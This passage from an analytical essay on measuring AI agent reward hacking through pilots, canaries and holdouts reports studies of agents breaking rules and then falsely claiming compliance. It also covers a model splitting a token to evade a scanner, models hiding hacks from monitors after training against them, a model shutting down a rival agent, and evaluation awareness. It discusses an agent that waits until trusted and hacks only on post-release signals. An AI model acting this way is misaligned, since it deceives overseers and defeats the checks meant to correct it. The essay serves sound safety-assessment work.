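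After a monitor fails once, the number of correct decisions needed to restore confidence in it can depend heavily on what the assessor knows about the failure. In one of their scenarios, the monitor makes a mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions, which had been enough for 95% confidence in a particular bound. An assessor who knows what kind of mistake it was may need about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence, while one who knows only that a failure occurred would calculate a need for about 10 billion.

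The difference arises because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two mistakes, in which case seeing that mistake would be strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. A bare count of failures doesn't show which mistake occurred. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never make the observed mistake, no number of later successes is guaranteed to restore the confidence.

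When the kind of failure is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for each possibility and using the lowest. The support company can avoid this problem by recording each hack's type, the customer affected and the harm that followed, so that a discouraging message about a slow router and one about a line with a medical alarm aren't both recorded as "1 hack". Salako and Muhammad's analysis assumes that the labels are right, so it doesn't cover a hack recorded as a success.

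Labels can also require knowing what would have happened otherwise. If the safety monitor brakes and the car doesn't crash, the braking may have been unnecessary, and analysts have to reconstruct the drive without it. They can't do this for a customer who cancels a subscription eight months after an unhelpful reply. To measure that kind of harm, a company needs a comparable group of customers who never got the new agent.

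### Harm that builds up

A holdout group provides that comparison for as long as the company maintains it. Suppose 1% of customers cancel each month under the old agent. The new agent is slightly less helpful, and for every month that customers have been using it, their monthly cancellation rate rises by another 0.02 percentage points. It is 1.02% in the first month and 1.24% in the twelfth. The formula used earlier for canaries gives the number of customers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

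| Length of comparison | Cancelled, old agent | Cancelled, new agent | Customers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00% | 1.02% | 3.9 million |
| 3 months | 2.97% | 3.09% | 330,000 |
| 6 months | 5.85% | 6.25% | 56,000 |
| 12 months | 11.36% | 12.75% | 8,700 |

Running the comparison for a year instead of a month reduces the number of customers needed about 450-fold, because the harm accumulates faster than the random variation. A canary would have almost no chance of detecting this decline in its first week, even with a perfect record of who had cancelled.

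The calculation assumes that customers cancel independently. A holdout of ten whole firms could have a much smaller effective sample size. Choosing customers at random within every firm is therefore better, provided the company can keep each customer on the same agent for the whole period.

The holdout must run long enough for the harm to appear and be counted. If customers have annual contracts, a six-month holdout will include only about half of their renewal dates, and a customer who renewed the day before the release won't decide again for a year. The company also has to keep the old agent working and secure throughout. If it keeps updating the new agent, the holdout will compare the old agent with a series of versions, and it may be unclear which one caused the harm.

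A holdout also leaves more customer problems unsolved when the new agent is better. Suppose ten held-out firms together produce 50,000 tickets a month, and the new agent would resolve five more tickets in every hundred. Keeping those firms on the old agent for six months would leave 15,000 more tickets unresolved. The company should decide in advance how large a benefit would justify ending the comparison early, and should use a sequential test if it plans to check the results repeatedly.

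Even a long holdout is a poor way to find the support agent's rare hack. If the company has a million customers and every discouraged customer cancels, the hack will cause at most 300 extra cancellations in six months, or about 0.03% of customers. Random variation in the cancellation rate of a 50,000-customer holdout would be around three times that percentage. The holdout is better suited to detecting weak effects on many people, which may be too subtle for a reviewer to notice in a single reply.

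### Google's experiments on advertising

Google found that showing an extra search ad can bring in more money immediately, but that users who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them all. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) called this "ads blindness" in *Focusing on the Long-term* and developed ways to measure it.

In one design, two random groups of users see different advertisements for weeks or months, and then both groups see the same ones. If the first group still clicks less, the difference must come from what those users learned earlier, because nothing else now differs between the groups. Another design compares people who have had the change for a long time with people who get it for the first time that day. This separates the learned response from the immediate one without ending the experiment.

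Hohnhold and colleagues found that the quality of the advertisements users saw, and of the pages these led to, affected how willing users were to click on advertisements later. Google used the findings to give quality more weight in its advertising auction, and it halved the number of advertisements on mobile search. A short test that measured only immediate revenue would have favoured showing more advertisements.

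The support company could use the same design by moving a random group of customers back to the old agent after six months with the new one. If this group then opens fewer tickets than customers who always had the old agent, they may have learned that asking for help is pointless. But they would also open fewer tickets if their routers were still working, so the company would have to phone both groups and ask.

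Waiting months for every decision is impractical, so Hohnhold and colleagues also used earlier experiments to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. But the prediction is a new proxy, and it can fail even if it was accurate before.

### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call a proxy for the outcome of interest a *surrogate*. In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate that predicts the outcome but makes the outcome worse. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already reduced. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the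 drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Let the treatment raise the surrogate by α, let each unit of the surrogate improve the outcome by β, and let γ be the treatment's effect on the outcome by any other route. Then

change in outcome = αβ + γ.

Both α and β can be positive while the total is negative, if γ is harmful enough. The surrogate would still predict the outcome just as well within each group, so checking the correlation again after the release wouldn't reveal the problem.

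Suppose customers whose tickets stay closed are 10 percentage points less likely to cancel because their problems were solved. The new agent raises the share of tickets that stay closed by 5 points, so the company predicts that the cancellation rate will fall by 0.5 points. But the agent's brusque tone drives away some customers whose problems it solves, which adds 1.2 points, so the rate rises by 0.7 points overall. If the six-month cancellation rate goes from 5.9% to 6.6%, a holdout needs about 19,000 independent customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

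The paradox can also arise when a surrogate predicts the outcome only because something else affects both. For example, customers with simple problems rarely reopen tickets and rarely cancel. Another cause is a treatment that improves the surrogate for the people to whom it matters least. The agent might keep many more tickets about opening hours closed, while a few more people with broken connections have to write in again. VanderWeele (2013) describes both causes, along with the separate harmful route.

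A company can reduce the risk by comparing the surrogate with the real outcome across many earlier releases. If a higher closure rate went with fewer cancellations in twenty randomised comparisons, the closure rate is a more believable guide to the next release. But those earlier releases may all have raised the closure rate by solving more problems, and a version trained with a new reward may raise it in another way. The company therefore has good reason to start a new holdout when it changes the reward, even if the surrogate has matched the real outcome every time before.

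## How a small stage differs from full deployment

If the company's monitoring is perfect and the 100,000-ticket pilot contains no hacks, the upper bound of 3 in 100,000 applies to tickets like the pilot's, from similar firms, under the pilot's permissions and supervision. Full release changes all of these conditions. Most of the changes make hacks more common or harder to stop, so the pilot's bound will usually be too low, though a few have the opposite effect.

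### A different mix of tasks

Pilot firms are seldom a random sample. The company asks clients who are keen to take part, and it may start the agent on easy tickets so that early mistakes do little harm. If the agent hacks mainly when it can't find an honest solution, the rate of hacking in a pilot of easy tickets will be lower than in full deployment.

If the company knows how the mix of tickets will change, it can correct for this by *reweighting*. It estimates the hack rate separately for each type of ticket, then averages the rates using each type's share at full scale:

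full-scale rate = Σ vₖ pₖ,

where vₖ is the share of type k at full scale and pₖ is its hack rate in the pilot. Here is an invented pilot in which the company found five hacks:

| Ticket type | Pilot tickets | Share at full scale | Hacks found | Expected hacks a month at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and deliveries | 60,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Technical faults | 39,000 | 40% | 3 | 31 |
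| Cancellations | 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 200 |

Without reweighting, five hacks in 100,000 tickets would suggest 50 a month at full scale. The reweighted estimate is 231, because the agent hacks most often on cancellations, which are ten times as common at full scale as in the pilot. This estimate is also much less certain, since 200 of the 231 are extrapolated from two observed hacks. The upper bound for cancellations alone is about 630 a month.

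A clean pilot needs a correction too. In the worst case, every hack happens in the type of ticket that the pilot underrepresents most, so the bound becomes

p_U ≈ (3/n) × max(vₖ/wₖ),

where wₖ is the type's share of the pilot. The largest ratio here is 10% to 1%, so a clean pilot allows 300 hacks a month instead of 30. The company could lower this bound by deliberately including more cancellations in the pilot. Williams and colleagues suggest similar oversampling to find rare failures in OpenAI's simulations.

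Reweighting fails for types of ticket that the pilot doesn't contain. Suppose none of the pilot firms is a bank, but at full scale banks will send the agent 20,000 fraud reports a month. The ratio vₖ/wₖ then has a zero in the denominator, and the pilot results would be consistent with the agent hacking on all 20,000. Williams and colleagues make the same point about new abilities. If a model can do things that earlier users couldn't ask for, those users' conversations may not reveal the risks under any weighting.

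The method also assumes that tickets of a given type are similar in the pilot and at full scale. A furniture shop's cancellations may be quick refunds, while a phone company's involve two-year contracts and customers the firm badly wants to keep. Finer categories would separate the two but leave fewer tickets in each.

### Seasonal change

The mix of tasks can change even if the users don't. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one ChatGPT model than it did between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the system prompt during those weeks. For the categories that changed most, the differences between models were larger. The weekly variation could make the rate from a two-week canary misleading.

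Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how quickly the use of a coding agent can change. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work.

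Seasonal change can bias the bound in either direction. If the support company's clients raise their prices every January, a pilot in March will contain few angry tickets about price rises, and a pilot in January may overestimate the hack rate for the rest of the year. The company can reweight only for the kinds of ticket it has seen.

### Longer tasks and more persistent agents

Companies often give a new agent short tasks. If each step has the same small chance h of containing a hack, a task of L steps contains one with probability

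1 − (1 − h)^L ≈ hL.

A 200-step task is then about 20 times as likely to contain a hack as a ten-step task. The company could allow for this by estimating the rate per step, but that works only if step 150 is no riskier than step 5. It may be riskier, because by step 150 an agent may have already tried every honest approach.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how an agent behaves when it is instructed to keep going. In each of 97 office scenarios, the agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule, such as by paying a grant that still needed a second signature. It could instead stop and report the problem. Breaking the rule is close to reward hacking, because the task then counts as complete although the organisation didn't want it done that way.

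Each of 12 open-weight models did the tasks with and without *persistence*. With persistence, the prompt told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Persistence raised the average violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated the rule in the request.

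The agents also worked longer, with a median of 41 tool calls instead of 22, but the instruction to finish seems to matter more than the number of steps. Half of the additional violations happened before the first reminder. When the software sent agents back to work without telling them to finish, the violation rate didn't differ significantly from that of runs without persistence in 23 of 24 comparisons. A pilot could therefore underestimate the violation rate if its users accept partial answers and later users don't.

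Where the agent learned the rule mattered even more than persistence. In 98.3% of violations of document rules under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it used any of the work tools. In one run, Gemma 4 12B reported that a grant was waiting for a signature, but after its second reminder it released the money through an option reserved for payments a bank had returned. When the user had stated the same rule, the model followed it through all six reminders.

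Violations could be considerably rarer in a pilot than in full deployment, because people who know they are trying out a new agent may spell out the rules in each request, while later users may assume the agent will follow the manual. For these 12 models, moving the rule from the request to a document made violations about seven times as common without persistence and five times as common with it.

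These rates are for tasks that the agent can't complete honestly, which are presumably a minority in ordinary offices. Lee and colleagues tested only open models, which differed greatly. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. A company would have to measure the effect for its own agent, without relying on the agent's reports. In 12 of the 20 violations that the researchers examined, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rule.

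### Permissions and supervision

A new agent usually has few permissions. If the agent can't issue refunds during the pilot, no hacks that involve refunds can occur. The pilot then provides no data on this type of hack, as with the bank's fraud reports, so the bound doesn't cover it.

Narrow permissions can also make hacks more common, because they leave the agent with more tasks it can't finish honestly. In the most common kind of violation that Lee and colleagues examined, the tools blocked the normal route and the agent took an emergency one. A company that gives its agent proper access to refunds may see fewer improvised workarounds, but also some new hacks that the access makes possible.

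Supervisors usually watch an agent more closely during a pilot than they will later. They notice more hacks, so the pilot is a better guide to what the agent tries to do. But they also stop some hacks from reaching customers, so counting only the completed ones gives a rate that is too low for a less supervised release. The company should record every action that a supervisor blocks and count the blocked hacks along with the completed ones.

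Users also relax their supervision without any decision by the company. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. If reviewing each action stops 90% of attempted hacks, new users would let through 28% of all attempts and experienced users 46%. A pilot of new users would therefore underestimate the rate of completed hacks by a factor of about 1.6.

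The real difference could be larger or smaller. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of its turns instead of 5%, so they still supervise it in another way. But people seem to supervise complex tasks least. Among agents that outside developers built on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

This adjustment takes time, and a month-long pilot contains only people in their first month with the agent. As people adjust, they may also give the agent more ambitious work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of independent work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks were partly responsible. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so a company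 that tracked only typical use would have missed the change.

### Hacks that spread between agents

Some effects occur only when many agents are in contact with one another, so they may hardly appear in a small stage. Vaid also ran the faulty-test experiment in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

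In teams of 256 whose members saw no earlier work, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, so team size alone didn't cause the cheating. The important factor is how often an agent sees another agent's hack, which depends on the design of the stage.

Suppose the support agent reads similar past tickets from the same firm before it replies, and each discouraging message leads to R more on average. If R is below 1, the total number of hacks is

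first hacks × (1 + R + R² + …) = first hacks / (1 − R).

With 50 original hacks a month and an R of 0.8 at full scale, the total would eventually reach 250 a month. But in a canary that handles 1% of each firm's tickets, almost all the past tickets come from the old agent, so R is only about 0.008 and the canary would show almost no spread. If R is 1 or more at full scale, the hack will keep spreading until something limits it, such as a supervisor noticing.

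A pilot that gives the agent every ticket at twenty firms is better here, because the histories at those firms will gradually fill with the agent's replies. This is another reason to run such a pilot as well as a thin canary, provided the pilot lasts long enough for the histories to change.

Catching the hacks may not be enough to stop them from spreading. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more, keeping cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. The support company could remove confirmed hacks from the histories its agent reads, although Vaid hasn't tested whether this works.

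The risk is probably lower for the support agent than in the networks. Vaid planted the first cheater and used only one model, and the agents kept returning to the same problem. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A support agent meets a new problem with every ticket, so its R may be close to zero. The company can check this by replaying histories with planted messages, as described earlier.

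Agents can also compete with one another at scale. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic ran a controlled test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. This behaviour could not occur in a pilot with one agent per workspace.

### When a model recognises a test

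A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.50 is chance, and the newest model from each of the three proprietary developers did better than its predecessors. These results measure how well models recognise tests when asked, not how often they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

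Live stages have a large advantage over traditional tests because a model is much less likely to mistake real use for a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. It could recognize the tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The production conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

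A canary has few such giveaways, because real customers write the tickets and receive the agent's replies. Suppose the worst case, in which a model never hacks when it thinks a task is a test. If a traditional test of 10,000 tasks found no hacks, the model might have thought only 110 of them were real work. The upper bound on its hack rate in real work would then be about 2.7%, not 0.03%. In 10,000 live tasks with no hacks, it would think about 9,460 were real work, so the bound would stay close to 0.03%. The 0.03% bound needs no correction if the same share of tasks look like tests at full scale.

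Evaluation awareness doesn't always make models behave better, so the correction could also go the other way. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the researchers found no systematic influence of this suspicion on outcomes. In one run, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test, decided that it was expected to pour a hazardous liquid, and poured it. By contrast, *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports that rewriting test prompts to look more like real use made models more honest and less deceptive. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that when other researchers altered models' internal sense of being in a test, the effects differed between models in both size and direction.

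Developers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on such tests and in 0.018% of production conversations. The low production rate is reassuring, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Even a live stage can contain clues that the agent is being closely monitored. Its instructions may mention a trial, its refund tool may be disconnected, or a supervisor may approve every action. A model could respond to these clues as it would to signs of a test. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task, and found that it became more common during o3's training, before any safety training. OpenAI warns that if a model behaves well mainly because it thinks someone is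 watching, it will behave well only where it believes this. It might, for instance, conclude that it is watched less in a service handling sensitive data because that service keeps fewer logs. If the support company supervises its pilot closely and then withdraws the supervisors, it removes the oversight that such a model would be responding to.

Metagaming has been rare in live use so far. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew where it was deployed.

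### A system that waits for trust

A system that behaves well until people trust it, and differently afterwards, would pass any finite stage. A clean pilot can even slightly raise the probability that a system is like this. Suppose that before the pilot, the company gives a 1% chance that its agent is waiting in this way, a 49% chance that it hacks once in 20,000 tickets, and a 50% chance that it never hacks. After a clean pilot with perfect monitoring, the chance that the agent is waiting rises to 1.9%, because the pilot almost rules out occasional hacking but can't distinguish an agent that is waiting from one that never hacks.

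How likely such a system is depends partly on how hard it is to hold off hacking until full release. The support agent has no memory of other tickets, so it would have to work out from each ticket alone whether the pilot is over. If it guessed wrong and hacked in more than 3 of every 100,000 pilot tickets, the pilot would probably contain a hack. A pilot without hacks is therefore evidence against an agent that guesses wrong that often. But the agent could avoid this mistake by acting only on a signal that can't occur during the pilot, such as a date next year or a refund limit that the company raises only after full release.

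Another argument against it is that current models may not pursue hidden goals consistently enough. Anthropic researchers found that as tasks get harder, models increasingly make different mistakes on different attempts. They expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the small stage is informative, because a model that fails at random will fail there too. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that the researchers measured consistency against known correct answers, which open-ended work doesn't have, and that their advice to concentrate on accidents doesn't follow. The researchers' result also concerns average failures on hard tasks, and a model could be erratic on those while responding reliably to a simple signal.

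Developers have become slightly less confident that their own models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". ITmedia reports that the reasons included tests in which Mythos 5 hid its own unwanted behaviour from evaluation. These controlled tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they show that the model can do this under pressure, not that it does so in ordinary work. Outside evaluators have had trouble settling the matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

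On the evidence, current models seem unlikely to be fully patient, mainly because they show so little sign in live use of knowing where they are deployed. It is more plausible that a model would cut corners somewhat more often when nothing suggests that anyone will check. Such a model would still hack sometimes during a supervised pilot, so the pilot could reveal the hack but would underestimate how often it happens after the supervisors leave.

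## When rollout results are used to repair and select the system

If the pilot turns up a hack, the company should fix it, but the pilot's tickets then come from an agent that the company no longer plans to release. The pilot also becomes weaker evidence about the released agent if the company picks a version because of its good results or feeds the results back into training.

### Choosing among versions

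Suppose ten versions of the support agent all send the discouraging message once in 20,000 tickets, and each gets its own canary of 10,000 tickets. Each version has a 61% chance of a clean run, so about six should pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.99%. The company is almost certain to get a clean run even though every version has the hack, so a clean run is no evidence against it. A pilot is much harder to pass by luck. A single version has a 0.7% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 6.5%.

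The upper bound can allow for this. In the worst case, all m versions hack at the same rate p, and the company wants at most a 5% chance that any of them gets through n tickets cleanly:

1 − (1 − e^(−np))^m = 0.05.

The upper bound on the hack rate is the usual 3/n for one version, 5.3/n for ten, and 7.6/n for a hundred. If a version is chosen from ten because its canary showed no hacks, there could still be as many as 530 hacks a month at full scale, compared with 300 if only one version had been tried. The increase is modest, but the company has to count every version it tried, including any that an engineer quickly abandoned.

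The correction doesn't help with hacks that the monitoring can't detect, and selecting versions with clean records favours those hacks. Suppose all ten versions hack on one in 2,500 tickets, and the monitoring catches every hack by nine of them and none by the tenth. Each of the nine has a 1.8% chance of a clean canary, while the tenth always has one. If the company picks at random among the versions with clean records, it has about a 92% chance of releasing the tenth.

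Machine learning teams know a milder form of this problem from test sets, the examples they hold back to measure a finished model. If ten versions each solve 80% of problems and the company tests them on 1,000 tickets each, the best will appear to solve about 82%. Reusing the same tickets inflates the score further when engineers study the results and adjust the next version, because they partly fit it to the quirks of those tickets. A replay set can be overused in this way, while a live canary at least gives each version new tickets.

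In practice, reusing a test can do little damage. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition test that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same, and Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than reuse. This is reassuring about average scores, but a record of zero rare hacks is more fragile because a single ticket can determine whether a version has that record.

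### Repairing a hack

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical use, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. Under that rule, evidence gathered before a repair does not count for the repaired agent. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that even this rule can be too lenient.

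Littlewood and Wright give the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must pass the standard test of 4,602 demands without a failure. If the software fails during the test, the operator could repair it and run the same test again. But that would ignore the earlier failure, which is evidence that the developers were less capable, or the problem harder, than previously thought. Littlewood and Wright assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged, and calculate that a test with one failure needs 6,635 demands in total. The repaired software must therefore complete another 5,635 demands if the failure came on the 1,000th, or 2,033 if it came on the 4,602nd.

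Likewise, if one of the support agent's tickets contains a hack, the company needs about 158,000 tickets in total to reach the clean pilot's bound of 3 hacks in 100,000. If the hack occurs on ticket 10,000, the company needs another 148,000 clean tickets. If it occurs on ticket 90,000, the company needs another 68,000.

For safety-critical systems, Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, which requires a specified probability that a specified number of further demands will all succeed. Under this rule, every failure lengthens the next test. In one of their examples, the first test again takes 4,602 demands, and if the last one fails, the next test takes 4,627. They acknowledge that neither rule allows for a repair that makes the system much worse.

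They also point out that a system will eventually pass any test if people repeat it often enough. Suppose the company restarts its count after every hack, but none of its repairs works. If the company requires 10,000 clean tickets in a row, the agent will still pass after about 13,000 tickets on average. If it requires 100,000, the agent will pass after an average of 2.9 million tickets, which would take nearly two and a half years at the pilot's pace.

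### When the old record still counts

Discarding the whole record seems wasteful after a small change. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much of it an assessor can keep, given a confidence c that the new system is no worse than the old one. They use conservative Bayesian inference, so their results are worst cases. If the old system fails at a known rate p_old, the worst-case chance that the new one fails on its next demand is

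1 − c(1 − p_old).

With 90% confidence, this is at least 10% no matter how good the old system was, because the remaining 10% of probability could belong to a system that always fails.

A short test removes most of that doubt. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst case falls from 11% before any testing to 0.5% after 10 demands without a failure, and to about 0.1% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.1%, because a system that is no worse than the old one could still fail just as often. An assessor who thinks the old system might be incapable of failing can reach a lower figure, but it is hard to believe that a language model is incapable of failing, since it gives almost every possible message some small probability.

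Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessor who reuses their beliefs about an old system for its replacement is too optimistic, even if they are certain that the new system is no worse. For example, suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its old agent hacks once in 1,000 tickets and a 50% chance that it never hacks. If it starts with the same beliefs about the repaired agent, a clean canary reduces the chance that the agent hacks to about 1 in 22,000, because at the old rate there should have been ten hacks. But perhaps the repair only cut the rate to one in 10,000, which would make the remaining hacks harder to find. An agent that hacks at that rate has a 37% chance of a clean canary, so the company should still believe there is a 27% chance that the repaired agent hacks.

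The kind of change therefore determines how much of the record carries over. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can only step in to prevent failures. The new system should then fail only where the old one would have failed, so an assessor can usually be very confident that it is no worse. The support company could similarly add ordinary code that intercepts messages about the back of the queue and passes the ticket to a person. Retraining the agent, however, can change its replies to any ticket, including tickets it used to handle well.

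Even the filter is safe to add only if the agent can't respond to it. When a scanner blocked an access token that OpenAI's long-running model was trying to use, the model split the token in two and reassembled it later. A support agent that gets an error message when the filter is triggered might try different wording.

A long record can also produce strange results if the assessor says too little about how the two systems are related. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in one city and is about to start in another where conditions are similar or easier. Clean miles in the old city at first reduce the number needed in the new one. But past roughly 500 million, more clean miles there start to count against the car, because the assessor's stated beliefs still allow it to be unsafe in the new city precisely when it is extremely safe in the old one. They expect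 readers to find that belief absurd, and advise assessors to check what evidence they have left out.

Their calculations cover only records without failures, but a company that repairs a hack has just seen a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, allow for earlier failures, but only in a single system that doesn't change. Until someone develops a method that handles both earlier failures and changes to the system, the company would be unwise to treat tickets from before a retraining as strong evidence about the retrained system.

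### Training on the rollout's measurements

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on live use. The company puts a version into production, observes how users respond, and turns the responses into rewards. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor ships a new version every five hours, and the method reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But the model also learned to make broken tool calls that avoided negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

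If the support company did this with its phone survey, it would reward the agent whenever a customer said the problem was solved. The agent might learn to solve more problems, or to convince customers that a router that drops out every evening is working normally. The survey, which had been the company's best check on the intended objective, would become another proxy. Cursor's schedule would also leave little time to test any one version. At full scale, the support agent handles about 6,900 tickets in five hours, so a clean record for one version would still be consistent with about 430 hacks a month.

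Training against a monitor can hide the hacks without stopping them. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for reasoning that revealed reward hacking could produce a model that still hacked but no longer showed it in its reasoning. Suppose the support agent hacks 50 times a month and the monitor catches 80% of them. If training lowers the catch rate to 20% but the agent hacks just as often, the recorded hacks fall from 40 to 10 a month, and the company will think it has solved most of the problem.

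Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, that could pass coding tasks by overwriting the tests. The model wrote no reasoning, so the monitors could use only its answers or its internal activity. When the researchers penalised it for hacks that another model flagged, most runs still ended in hacking, and the hacks looked more legitimate: 29% had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor.

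A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes matched or outperformed realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit mistakes that have no pattern. The company should therefore measure its monitor's sensitivity again after training an agent against it, using that agent's hacks.

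Some monitors did help. Wong and colleagues used a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier training problems, and brought sycophancy in a medical chat task down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Developers therefore have reason not to rule out training on what a monitor finds.

OpenAI's experience also supports using rollout results to repair a system. OpenAI reports that improving its long-running model on evaluations built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production, but gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The safer behaviour is evidence that the repair extended beyond the cases in the evaluations, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI could detect. Higher evaluation scores alone would not have shown this, because the model could have learned only those particular cases.

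### The price of independent evidence

The simplest remedy is for the company to run each new version on fresh traffic and count only the results from tickets that played no part in the change. A full pilot takes a month, so five rounds of repairs take at least five months, during which most customers keep the old agent. Replaying the tickets that contained the original hacks is much quicker, but it tests only whether the repair works on those tickets.

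The company can also keep some metrics and monitors out of training. It could train on reopened tickets, for instance, and use phone calls only to judge the result. But the metric it holds out may be its best training signal. Keeping that metric entirely out of training is also hard, because people see the results and act on them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) warns that using a monitor of reasoning to find and patch loopholes could put "evolutionary pressure" on reasoning over several training runs, even if no run rewards the model for satisfying the monitor.

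A separate monitor may not be independent either. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the model learned tricks that also worked on three judges that had played no part in the training. Those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34% in the runs where the main judge's accuracy fell by 43%.

Developers sometimes break the separation by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses cases in which grader models could see the reasoning of the model being trained. This affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Anthropic models, and an affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the problem only after building a system to search for it. It found no clear damage, based partly on a measure of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, proposed by Guan, Wang and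 colleagues in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Redwood Research mostly agreed, but noted that the measure could miss a narrow change, such as a model no longer mentioning a bad goal it used to mention once in a thousand attempts.

A reserved final stage gives stronger protection. The company does all its selecting and repairing at twenty firms, freezes the agent, and then runs it at twenty unused firms. It uses the result only to decide whether to release the agent. If it uses the result to repair the agent instead, it needs another twenty unused firms for the next attempt, so a total of 200 firms allows at most nine attempts.

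Repeated attempts also give a bad agent more chances to pass. To keep the total chance of passing one at 5%, the company can allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and so on. For a rate of 3 hacks per 100,000 tickets, the first attempt then requires about 123,000 clean tickets instead of 100,000, and each later attempt requires about 23,000 more than the one before.

If the final stage reveals a hack, the company must choose between an agent with a known fault and a repaired one it hasn't tested. For the discouraging message, a filter in ordinary code may be the best fix, because most of the final stage's evidence would still apply. If only retraining can fix a fault, the company needs to run another final stage.

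## Deciding how large the next stage may be

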